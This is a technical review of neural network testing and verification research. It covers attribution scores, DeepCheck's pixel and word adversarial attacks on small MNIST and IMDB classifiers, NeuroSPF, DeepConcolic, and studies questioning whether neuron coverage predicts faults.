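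Multiplying by the input value also hides the influence of features whose value is zero. Within the region, coi is exactly the amount by which the label's score would fall if the feature were set to zero. A black pixel already has value zero, so its coi is always zero, however much the score would change if the pixel turned white. Black pixels can still be evidence, since the dark area where a 7 would have its bar helps to identify a 1.

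The blind spot also makes coi's pictures look more convincing than they should. Gopinath and colleagues concede that its good results on MNIST seem "a little obvious", because the background is always zero. Even a network with random weights would probably have its highest coi scores on the digit, because every background pixel scores zero and about half of the inked pixels would score above zero.

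Which pixels get a coi of zero depends on the image's encoding. Suppose we encode black as 1 and white as 0, and adjust the first layer's weights and biases so that the network gives every picture the same scores as before. Then coi is zero on fully white strokes and generally non-zero on the background. The scale of the inputs also affects coi. In the preprint's image of a 3, pixel 434 has a co of 0.914 and a coi of 1.365, so its input value must have been about 1.49, outside the usual range from 0 to 1.

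Finally, the attributions leave out the constant term. At the two-input network's original input, score B is 0.2, all of it from the constant term. Raising B's output bias from 0.2 to 0.7 puts B above A and changes the label, but abs, co and coi stay the same for both scores. The problem is general because, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, a linear function of D features has D + 1 parameters, so D scores cannot summarise it.

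Srinivas and Fleuret account for the missing part by scoring the biases as well. When x1 and x2 are both 0.6, score B is 0.5. The input x2 contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, the second unit's bias contributes 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5, and the output bias contributes 0.2. These contributions add up exactly to the score, but a bias is harder to show a user than a pixel. Ignoring the biases may leave out a lot in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that hidden constants, such as the running averages in normalisation layers, are often much larger than the explicit biases.

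### Averaging over a line of inputs

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions like the one around x2 = 0.3. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero although x is the only possible cause of the output. They require that a feature get a non-zero score if an input and a reference input, the baseline, differ only in that feature and give different outputs.

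The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along it:

IGj = (xj − x′j) × (average of ∂y/∂xj over the line)

The usual implementation samples 20 to 300 points on the line. In a ReLU network, the average is the sum of the coefficients of xj in the regions (execution paths) that the line crosses, each weighted by the share of the line inside that region. Within each region, the change in the output equals the sum of each coefficient times the change in its feature. Summing over the regions shows that the scores add up to y(x) − y(x′), a property called completeness.

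Applied to A's lead over B at x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.3, the method gives very different answers for two baselines:

| Attribution of A's lead | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| coi | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1) | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

From (0, 0), the line never leaves the original region, so the average equals the local coefficient and x2 still gets zero. From (1, 1), the second unit is on for five sevenths of the line, and x2 gets the larger score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) constructs a failure similar to the one from (0, 0), using a single ReLU unit that is off along the whole line.

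Integrated gradients can cover more than one region, but only if the line from the baseline to the input crosses the regions that matter. The constant term leaves no gap in the sum because the method divides up the difference between two outputs, but the output at the baseline remains unexplained. Any feature equal to its baseline value gets zero attribution, so black pixels still get zero with the black baseline image that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. Applying the method to one label's score also doesn't explain that label's lead over the others.

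Choosing a baseline remains difficult. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the zero baseline is often pathological for images because black pixels are themselves features, and *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. The case for the straight-line path is also weaker than it first seemed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and offer other sets of axioms that uniquely characterize it.

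*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that in a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline, so the extra computation for integrated gradients doesn't change the attributions. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every total by the same number and changes no sign, so the line from the baseline to the input, apart from its starting point, lies on one execution path. Coi is therefore complete in these networks. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried.

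In networks with biases, complete feature scores can change within a linear region. The inputs (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 1) lie in the same region of the two-input network, where the lead has coefficients of 1 and −3. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients give 0.6 and −0.3 at (0.6, 0.6), but 1 and −1.5 at (1, 1). By these scores, x1 is more important at the first point and x2 at the second, although the lead responds to small changes in the same way at both. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that, in general, no set of feature scores can be complete and also stay constant throughout each linear region.

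*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and that, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, score each feature from its own function. Integrated gradients and the popular method SHAP both qualify. For sufficiently rich classes of models, someone who sees only such scores can do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output near the input. The plain gradient does give the direction for very small changes. The sign of a score can mislead, as in the last row of the table, where x1 gets −0.4 although raising x1 always increases A's lead.

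Their remedy is to choose the question first and then run the model on altered inputs. In the two-input network, this would quickly show the influence of x2.

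## Case studies of DeepCheck on small image and text networks

Gopinath and colleagues tried DeepCheck on two small networks, one that classifies handwritten digits and one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

### One-pixel attacks on ten digits

The digit network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of ten ReLU units each, and ten output scores. Gopinath and colleagues trained it on the 60,000 MNIST training images and report 92% accuracy. They acknowledge that both of their networks fall short of the state of the art, but say simple networks were easier for their tool to analyse.

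The DeepCheck researchers took ten images from the training data, one of each digit, but did not say how they chose them. For each image, they made the 784 pixels symbolic one at a time and used Z3 to search for a pixel value that changes the label but not the activation pattern.

Every image had at least one attackable pixel. The table's last four columns give the number of pixels tried up to and including the first successful one. Scan order runs row by row from the top left corner. The other three orders follow DeepCheck's importance scores: the coefficient's absolute value (abs), its signed value (co), and its signed value times the input (coi).

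| Image | Attackable pixels | Wrong label | Scan order | abs | co | coi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 244 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 489 | 60 | 23 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 516 | 119 | 66 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 346 | 254 | 169 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 71 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 36 | 3 | 103 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 or 8 | 486 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 47 | 9 | 156 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 211 | 142 | 86 | 19 |
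| 9 | 3 | 4 | 240 | 169 | 98 | 13 |

The researchers tested 7,840 pixels and found that 126 of them (1.6%) were attackable. The images of 0, 5 and 7 contain 108 of these. The image of 6 has only one, which makes the network classify the image as a 5 at some values and as an 8 at others.

These counts are lower bounds, because they include only same-path attacks. The queries do not support Gopinath and colleagues' description of the network as mostly robust on the 3 and the 6, which they base on each having just one attackable pixel. The tables also omit the values Z3 found, so a reader cannot tell how visible most of the changes would be.

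According to the papers, the attack on the 3 turns one pixel black, which changes the network's label to 8. MNIST's background is black, so the attack removes a speck of ink, whereas a person would add ink to turn a 3 into an 8.

The 3 also shows that coi is only a rough guide to attacks. Its top-ranked pixel has a coi of 1.365, so blackening that pixel would lower the score for 3 by 1.365 if the path stayed the same. The pixel that DeepCheck attacked ranks 21st, with a coi of at most 0.625, but it is the only one of the 784 pixels with a same-path attack. Perhaps blackening the top-ranked pixel also lowers the score for 8, or switches a ReLU unit before the label changes. Coi does not reflect either possibility.

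### How much the ranking helps

Gopinath and colleagues argue that importance scores make attacks quicker to find. They cite the image of the 3, where finding an attack takes 346 tries in scan order and 21 in coi order. Averaged over the ten images, the first attack takes 286 tries in scan order, 77 by abs, 45 by co and 8 by coi. For four images, the first pixel in the coi ranking is attackable.

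Scan order is a weak baseline, however, because it begins in the top margin, which is blank in most digit images. If k of the 784 pixels are attackable, trying pixels in random order takes 785/(k + 1) attempts on average to find one. For the 7, which has 47 attackable pixels, that is about 16 attempts, compared with 156 in scan order. Across all ten images, random order would average about 197 attempts, which is still far more than ranking by coi takes.

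Much of coi's advantage may come from putting inked pixels at the top of the ranking, since black pixels have a coi of zero. A typical MNIST digit has roughly 150 inked pixels, and trying them in random order would reach the 3's attackable pixel after about 75 attempts on average. The rankings that ignore pixel values do much worse on this image, taking 254 attempts with abs and 169 with co. The papers do not compare coi with a random ordering of inked pixels, which would show how much the coefficients add.

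The full-length paper also overstates how many attacks a shortlist finds. In their discussion, Gopinath and colleagues write that exploring the top 10% of pixels (78 of them) helps to generate all possible one-pixel attacks. But by their own counts, the top 10% by coi contains every attackable pixel for only five of the ten images (the 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8). It contains 17 of 25 for the 0, 4 of 6 for the 4, 18 of 36 for the 5, 22 of 47 for the 7 and 2 of 3 for the 9. Across all ten images, it contains 72 of the 126 attackable pixels, or 57%. Earlier in the paper, they correctly state that the shortlist is sufficient for half of the images.

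In the preprint, Gopinath and colleagues make a smaller error in the other direction, writing that the top 5% by coi includes all the attackable pixels for three images when their table shows four.

Lengthening the coi shortlist from 78 pixels to 235 (the top 30%) adds only one attackable pixel, for a total of 73, while the abs total rises from 30 to 71. The likely reason is that coi cannot give a high rank to attackable pixels that are black, which score zero, or to inked ones with negative coefficients, which score below zero. The researchers observe that the attackable pixels lie on the digit or very close to it, and those beside a stroke may well be black. For the 4, the top 30% by abs includes all six attackable pixels, but the top 30% by coi includes only four. One of the six is in the third row of the image, where MNIST digits rarely reach.

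A developer who wants one quick attack should therefore start with coi. Finding all the attacks on an image requires querying all 784 pixels, which is feasible for a network of this size.

The researchers also treat the rankings as explanations. They coloured the highest-scoring pixels in each image and judged by eye that these pixels trace the digit, most closely for coi. For the 3, they write that the important pixels avoid the background and the edges, but this does not hold for all three scores. Gopinath and colleagues list pixel 742 as the top pixel by both abs and co. They number the pixels from 0 at the top left to 783 at the bottom right, so pixel 742 is in the second row from the bottom.

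### Attacks on pairs of pixels

Gopinath and colleagues considered it impractical to check all 306,936 pairs of pixels in an image (misprinted as 306,946 in the full-length paper). For each image, they tested only the 741 pairs formed by the top 39 pixels by coi, or about 0.24% of the total.

The next table divides the attacks they found into those that use a pixel already attackable on its own and those that do not.

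| Image | Attacks found | With a singly attackable pixel | Without one | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 548 | 488 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 | 198 | 111 | 87 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 48 | 38 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 93 | 38 | 55 | 8 |
| 4 | 260 | 146 | 114 | 6 |
| 5 | 463 | 363 | 100 | 3 |
| 6 | 287 | 101 | 186 | 1, 3, 5, 8 |
| 7 | 651 | 576 | 75 | 8, 9 |
| 8 | 111 | 75 | 36 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 9 | 171 | 75 | 96 | 4 |
| Total | 2,830 | 2,011 | 819 | |

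The 2,011 attacks in the third column add almost nothing to the one-pixel results. If a pixel is attackable on its own, every pair that contains it is attackable too, since the solver can leave the second pixel at its original value. The 3, for example, has one attackable pixel on its shortlist, which forms pairs with the 38 others, matching the 38 attacks in the table.

The 819 attacks in the fourth column are the main finding, because neither pixel in the pair is attackable alone. In the full-length paper, Gopinath and colleagues mistakenly describe 819 as the number of attackable pixels discovered for two-pixel attacks. It can't be a pixel count, because the ten shortlists contain only 390 pixels in total.

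Even as a count of pairs, 819 may be slightly too high. The image of the 6 also has only one pixel that can be attacked on its own, so at most 38 of its pairs can include such a pixel, but the table shows 101. For the 7, the table shows 576, but at most 551 pairs are possible. Both images can be altered to produce more than one wrong label, so the researchers probably counted some pairs once for each label. The fourth column may include similar duplicates.

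The number of single pixels that can be attacked is a poor guide to how vulnerable an image is to two-pixel changes. The image of the 6 has only one such pixel, but it has the most attacks in the fourth column, and they lead to more wrong labels than the attacks on any other image.

Gopinath and colleagues also report how quickly the search succeeds. The top two pixels by coi form an attack for seven images, and the top four contain one for nine, so the search needs to try at most six pairs for each of those nine. In five of the seven (the 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7), however, one of the top two pixels is attackable alone. For the other four images, the search soon finds a pair in which neither pixel is attackable alone. It needs the top two pixels for the 1 and the 9, the top three for the 3, and the top four for the 8. For the 2, it succeeds only at the 19th pixel, the only pixel in that image that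 is attackable alone.

### How far the digit results generalise

DeepCheck found an adversarial example for each of ten digits, and a single example is enough to prove that an attack is possible. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) had already shown that altering one pixel could change the labels of colour photographs, and Bastani and colleagues had found adversarial examples inside an image's own linear region when every pixel could change. DeepCheck showed that changing one pixel can be enough even when the activation pattern stays the same. Gopinath and colleagues call this surprising and point out that earlier testing tools would have missed such attacks because they looked for inputs that activate new neurons.

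The study provides much weaker evidence of how common these attacks are. Even if the researchers had drawn the ten images at random, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The images also came from the network's training data, and the network may behave differently on new ones.

The bigger uncertainty is the network itself, which seems unusually fragile. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) cites a median of nine changed pixels for an attack on an ordinary convolutional network trained on MNIST. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) tested nine larger MNIST networks on 100 images each. For every network, they proved that at least 84 of the images keep their label however any three pixels are changed. Some of those networks were trained to resist such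 attacks, so the comparison is loose. Still, a network that can be made to mislabel every tested image by changing one pixel is no guide to MNIST classifiers in general, and both of the 2019 papers on DeepCheck leave larger networks to future work.

### Changing words in film reviews

Attacking text takes an extra step because a solver can't adjust a word numerically the way it adjusts a pixel's brightness. The review network represents each word by an embedding, a list of 30 numbers chosen so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Its input is 30 words, and for longer reviews it uses only the last 30. A convolutional layer applies 64 filters to each run of three consecutive words, which gives 28 × 64 = 1,792 ReLU units. A final layer combines these into one score, which a sigmoid function converts to a number between 0 and 1. Gopinath and colleagues trained the network on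 half of a set of 50,000 IMDB film reviews. Its accuracy is 76%, on a task where guessing would get about half right.

The attack on a review proceeds in five steps:

1. Compute an importance score for each of the 30 numbers that represent a word, and add them up to get a score for the word.
2. Take the k highest-scoring words and make all their numbers symbolic, which gives 30·k unknowns.
3. Have a linear programming solver find values that keep the activation pattern and reverse the verdict.
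4. Replace each resulting list of numbers by the nearest embedding of a real word, measured by straight-line distance.
5. Run the network on the new text to check that the verdict has really changed.

The last step is essential because the fourth replaces the solver's solution with the nearest real word, whose embedding may be far from that solution and may switch some ReLU units. Gopinath and colleagues report that the verdict sometimes did not change after the replacement. They left those cases out of their table, so it is unclear how often the method works. They ran the network on the texts they did list and confirmed that the verdict changed, but these texts need not follow the original path.

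The researchers report attacks on 11 excerpts. They compared how many words they had to change when choosing words by importance and when choosing them at random.

| Excerpt | True label | Network's label before the attack | Words changed, by importance | Words changed, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | positive | 4 | 26 |
| 2 | positive | positive | 13 | 27 |
| 3 | positive | positive | 9 | 21 |
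| 4 | negative | negative | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | positive | positive | 17 | 9 |
| 6 | positive | negative | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | negative | negative | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | negative | positive | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | positive | positive | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | positive | positive | 7 | 5 |
| 11 | negative | negative | 3 | 22 |

Selection by importance needed fewer words than random selection in 7 of the 11 excerpts. That split is weak evidence on its own, because one at least as favourable to importance would occur about 27% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The sizes of the differences are stronger evidence. Selection by importance needed 6.7 words on average, and random selection needed 14.4. In the four excerpts where random selection needed fewer words, the difference was two or three words in three cases and eight in the other.

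The network had misclassified excerpts 1, 6 and 8 before any attack. Reversing those classifications gives the correct labels, so these are hardly adversarial examples in the usual sense. Importance did better in six of the remaining eight excerpts.

Gopinath and colleagues also write that coi identified attackable words better than abs and co did, but they give no figures for this comparison.

### Whether the altered reviews keep their meaning

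An altered review counts as an adversarial example only if a person would still read it as having the original sentiment. The paper describes the replacements for two of the 11 excerpts, and no independent readers rated any of them.

In excerpt 7, a complaint about a comedian's delivery, "irritating" becomes "stupid" and "this" becomes "mode". The network then labels the text positive. The second replacement makes the final phrase meaningless, but the attack is convincing because "stupid" is at least as harsh as "irritating" and the excerpt still says that the performance is never funny.

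In excerpt 9, the writer recommends a film. The attack replaces "good" with "breakdown", "film" with "confronts" and "highly" with "terrific", so the opening words become "breakdown confronts i terrific recommend". Gopinath and colleagues admit that this is a bit nonsensical but maintain that the sentiment is still positive. A reader would probably still guess that the writer liked the film, because the word "recommend" remains. But the attack has removed the plainest praise in the excerpt, so a network that becomes less sure about it is not clearly making a mistake.

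For the other nine, the main clue to whether the sentiment survived is the number of changes. Changing 13 or 17 words out of about 30 rewrites much of the text and could easily change its sentiment. The method's conditions concern the path and the verdict, so a new word need not be close in meaning to the old one. Even requiring a nearby embedding would not guarantee a similar meaning, because words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often occur in similar contexts and can therefore have similar embeddings. If an attack replaced one with the other, the new verdict would be correct.

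The review study shows that the path method can be extended from pixels to words and can occasionally find a real weakness, but not that the method reliably preserves a text's meaning.

### NeuroSPF

DeepCheck was a specialised tool. In *NeuroSPF*, Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) instead adapted Symbolic PathFinder, an established program that executes Java code symbolically. The group included Gopinath and Păsăreanu from the DeepCheck team and Youcheng Sun, first author of the DeepConcolic preprint.

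NeuroSPF translates a network trained with Keras into an equivalent Java program. It also writes files for the weights and a configuration file that sets the solver and the range of the symbolic values. It supports convolutional, max-pooling and fully connected layers. The user marks inputs, or the network's weights and biases, as symbolic. If the weights are symbolic, a solver can look for new values that repair the network. *NNrepair* (2021) builds on NeuroSPF and uses this kind of repair for inaccurate networks, hidden backdoors and adversarial examples.

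To demonstrate an attack, Usman and colleagues chose a random MNIST image of an 8, made one pixel near the centre symbolic, and added an assertion that the label must remain 8. After 54 seconds, the tool found a counterexample in which raising the pixel from 0 to 218 (out of 255) changes the label to 9. Unlike DeepCheck's query, this search does not require the altered image to keep the original activation pattern, because the assertion concerns only the label.

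The demonstration covers one pixel of one image, and the researchers present it as an illustration. If every pixel took as long, checking all 784 in an image would take almost 12 hours.

Their other experiment measured how long the translated networks take to label 100 images, without any search for attacks:

| Network | Keras | Plain Java | Symbolic PathFinder alone | NeuroSPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
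| MNIST, lower accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | over 1 hour | 34.1 s |
| MNIST, higher accuracy | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 2,424.3 s | 43.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 s | 4.2 s | over 1 hour | 1,908.1 s |

All the versions that finished had the same accuracy, which is evidence that the translation is correct. NeuroSPF is faster than Symbolic PathFinder alone because it loads the weights without using Symbolic PathFinder's virtual machine, which interprets Java instructions slowly. Labelling the photographs still takes about 19,000 times as long as in Keras.

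Usman and colleagues caution that these times do not show how well symbolic analysis would scale, which depends on the number of unknowns, paths and constraints. They expect making every input symbolic will probably be too slow without specialised heuristics, and suggest using attribution scores like DeepCheck's to choose which pixels to make symbolic.

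## Experiments that switch neurons on to raise test coverage

DeepConcolic, the tool by Sun and colleagues, switches on neurons that the existing tests leave off, whereas DeepCheck keeps every neuron in its original state. The goal of covering more neurons comes from software testing, where programmers often judge a set of tests by its statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes. They do this because a bug in a statement that never runs cannot show up. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart for networks, on the reasoning that tests which activate more neurons explore more of the network's behaviour. DeepConcolic defines neuron coverage as the percentage of hidden neurons that at least one test switches on.

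### How DeepConcolic generates a test

The tool starts with a collection of tests that may contain just one image, and proceeds as follows:

1. List the hidden neurons that no test in the collection switches on.
2. Run the network on every test, and choose the neuron and the test for which the neuron's total comes closest to being positive. (Totals are larger in some layers than in others, so the tool rescales them layer by layer.)
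3. Write down a new activation pattern in which the chosen neuron is on and every neuron in the earlier layers keeps the state it has for the chosen test.
4. Have a linear programming solver find the input nearest to the chosen test that fits this pattern.
5. Add the new input to the collection if it lies within a set distance of an image with a known label.
6. Repeat until the tests cover every neuron or the computing budget for the remaining ones runs out.
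7. Compare the network's label for each new test with its label for the nearest known image. If the labels differ, the test is an adversarial example.

With the earlier layers fixed, the chosen neuron's total is a linear function of the pixels, so the solver handles the same kind of problem as in DeepCheck. Neurons in the same layer and in later layers may take any state, because they do not affect that total. The L-infinity distance also fits into a linear programme, because the solver can minimise one extra unknown, d, while requiring that no pixel changes by more than d.

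If the programme has no solution, the neuron may still be reachable from another test whose earlier layers have a different pattern.

The two-input network from the discussion of proofs shows that a test can reach full neuron coverage without finding an adversarial example. At x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.3, the first unit is on and the second is off, so neuron coverage is 50%. To switch the second unit on, x2 must rise to 0.5, a distance of 0.2, where the unit's total is exactly zero (DeepConcolic counts zero as on). The solver may also move x1 by up to 0.2 without increasing the distance, but score A is still at least 0.4 and score B is 0.2, so the label remains A. Neuron coverage is now 100%, and the tool stops without an adversarial example, although changing both inputs by just over 0.25 would flip the label.

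This is a general weakness of looking for the nearest input. A ReLU's output rises from zero without a jump, so a neuron that has only just switched on contributes almost nothing to the scores, and any change of label has to come from the movement of the input. DeepConcolic's linear programme contains no condition on the label, whereas DeepCheck's query and the search in PyCT, a later concolic tester, both include one.

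### Coverage compared with DeepXplore

DeepXplore uses gradients to generate tests. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it takes several networks for the same task and changes an image both to make the networks disagree and to activate more neurons. The user restricts the changes to kinds that might occur in practice, such as different lighting, a patch that hides part of the image (occlusion) or small black spots (blackout).

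Sun and colleagues started both tools from a randomly chosen image and measured neuron coverage on one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10:

| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity distance | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 distance | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

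(Counting changed pixels is not a linear operation, so for the L0 distance DeepConcolic uses a global optimiser, which members of the group also compared with gradient-based attacks.)

Sun and colleagues say DeepConcolic achieves much higher coverage than any of DeepXplore's modes. That is fair for MNIST, where the gap is 13 to 17 percentage points, but on CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic with the L-infinity distance beats DeepXplore's blackout mode by less than two points.

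The running times also differed greatly. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had up to 12 hours. Restarting DeepXplore from new images for 12 hours might well have narrowed the gap, but the researchers report no such run.

It is also unclear how hard high neuron coverage is to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random test inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and adds that two inputs fully covered LeNet-1, a small network for MNIST. But DeepXplore's developers found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three networks.

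Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of an active neuron. Many researchers count a neuron as active only if its output, rescaled to 0–1 within its layer, exceeds a threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of 100 ordinary test images at several thresholds. On a small fully connected MNIST network, coverage was 96% at a threshold of 0 and 15% at 0.5. DeepConcolic's definition is closest to a threshold of 0, so its 97.60% coverage may be no higher than a hundred unmodified images would achieve. Its advantage is that it can start from one image.

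### How many of the tests were adversarial

Sun and colleagues also tried two stricter criteria. One is sign-sign coverage, which counts a pair of neurons in adjacent layers as covered when both switch state between two tests while the rest of the earlier layer stays the same. This shows that the earlier neuron can affect the later one on its own. Sign-sign coverage is modelled on MC/DC, a criterion for conventional code. Industrial standards for cars and aircraft require MC/DC, according to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021).

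Neuron boundary coverage, from *DeepGauge* (2018), requires tests that push a neuron's value above an upper bound or below a lower one. The bounds are normally the highest and lowest values the neuron reached on the training data. For this criterion, DeepConcolic keeps the entire activation pattern, as DeepCheck does, and adds the bound as one more inequality.

The next table gives the percentage of tests that were adversarial, with the smallest distance found in brackets:

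| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% (0.0039) | 0.79% (0.0039) | 0.53% (1 pixel) | 5.59% (1 pixel) |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% (0.1215) | 0.36% (0.0039) | – | – |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% (0.0806) | 7.71% (0.0113) | 0.09% (1 pixel) | 4.13% (1 pixel) |

The two gaps are there because the global optimiser was too slow for sign-sign coverage. In six of the ten settings, fewer than 1% of the tests were adversarial.

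The smallest distances are impressive. A change of 0.0039 is one step on a scale of 255 grey levels, and one pixel is the fewest an attack can alter. But each figure describes only the best example in its setting. The researchers accepted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, or up to 100 pixels. Some of the MNIST examples they print gradually swap black and white, which is easy to see.

The rows are hard to compare because the tests for neuron coverage started from a single image, whereas the tests for the other two criteria started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons.

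On MNIST, neuron coverage was nearly the same for the two distances (97.60% and 95.91%), but the share of adversarial tests was 26 times as high for L-infinity as for the other. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria with several distance measures. A simpler reading is that neuron coverage is a poor indicator of how many adversarial examples a set of tests contains.

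A control group of inputs, equally far from the original image but generated without any coverage goal, would help to settle this. The paper has a random baseline only for a different task, finding two nearby inputs between which the output changes quickly. For one MNIST image, the highest ratio of output change to input change was 3.23 among a million random pairs and 10.38 with DeepConcolic. DeepConcolic used a step-by-step search that does not set any neuron's state, so this result is not evidence for neuron coverage.

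### Whether coverage tracks faults

Early support for coverage came largely from adversarial examples. DeepGauge's developers found that adding them to a test set tended to raise its coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for the faults that coverage-guided tools had found. Adversarial examples occur nearly everywhere in the space that the criteria divide finely, so a search for them will succeed whether or not coverage is high.

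Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a much larger scale. They added a term to the objective of two standard gradient-based attacks, CW and PGD. The term rewards even activity across a layer, and so switches on inactive neurons. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that classify images or steer a car.

The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% when the term had no weight to 35% at the heaviest weight. The researchers then correlated coverage with attack success for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (above 0.7). Both came from the same ten-layer network under the CW attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, that network had a correlation of −0.67.

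An experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues suggests a reason. They took 300 MNIST images, 30 of each digit, that the network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%. The network now misclassified many of the images, largely as 8s, and gave that label to 45% of the set. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage is to make every image look more like an 8.

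The falling success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that must also satisfy a second goal will usually do worse at the first, whatever the second goal is. This problem also affects the correlations to some extent, since they come from the same test suites. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation, not of causation. They warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but do not call it useless.

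They did not test DeepConcolic, whose linear programme has no attack goal that could conflict with coverage. They examined test suites from DeepXplore and again found no strong positive correlation. Many of the driving scenes produced by DeepXplore and DeepTest, a related tool, were completely white but still labelled with the original steering angle as the correct answer.

Evidence from ordinary mistakes doesn't support coverage either. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets, though they found a positive correlation when the sets included adversarial inputs. The lack of correlation in natural test sets is the more serious problem for a developer who wants to know how a network will handle normal use.

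### Replies to the objection

The best argument for coverage-guided testing is that it may find different faults from gradient-based generation. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that gradient-based generation uncovered more defects and improved robustness more. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison and also found gradient-based methods more effective, but it found that retraining a network with them does not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover.

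They checked whether this was merely because coverage-driven tools use image changes that a gradient method cannot reproduce. The defects remained even when they allowed only differentiable changes. The kind of image change may still matter more than the coverage, since a brightness shift, for example, is differentiable but quite unlike the pixel noise of a typical attack.

Other researchers accept the objection and look for a better criterion. *NPC* (2022) argues that a coverage score should rise only when the tests exercise new decision logic, which counting active neurons does not ensure. It identifies the neurons that matter most to a decision, links them across layers into paths, and measures how many of these paths the tests cover.

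NLC, a criterion from 2023, adds up the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs instead of using on/off states. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that this measure can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two more tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

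Kim and colleagues also dispute the standard by which most of these studies judge coverage criteria. They argue that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults, because a test set made up entirely of edge cases may expose many faults and still cover little. If so, a weak correlation with attack success does not prove that a criterion is worthless. They recommend judging criteria by a variety of faults, including real programming and training mistakes and artificial ones planted in the network.

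A small trial of this approach used 101 copies of a CIFAR-10 training setup, each with planted faults. The ordinary test images detected 44 of the faulty networks, and the same images with adversarial noise too weak to change their labels detected 46. This tiny difference is enough to refute the assumption in NLC's evaluation that images with such noise must be the weaker test.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the 2025 survey, lists 19 empirical studies and finds the evidence linking coverage to robustness or fairness generally discouraging. The evidence is better for surprise coverage, which measures how far the neurons' responses to the tests range from those seen in training. In one of the studies, surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples in test sets of equal size, while coverage based on individual neurons' outputs did not.

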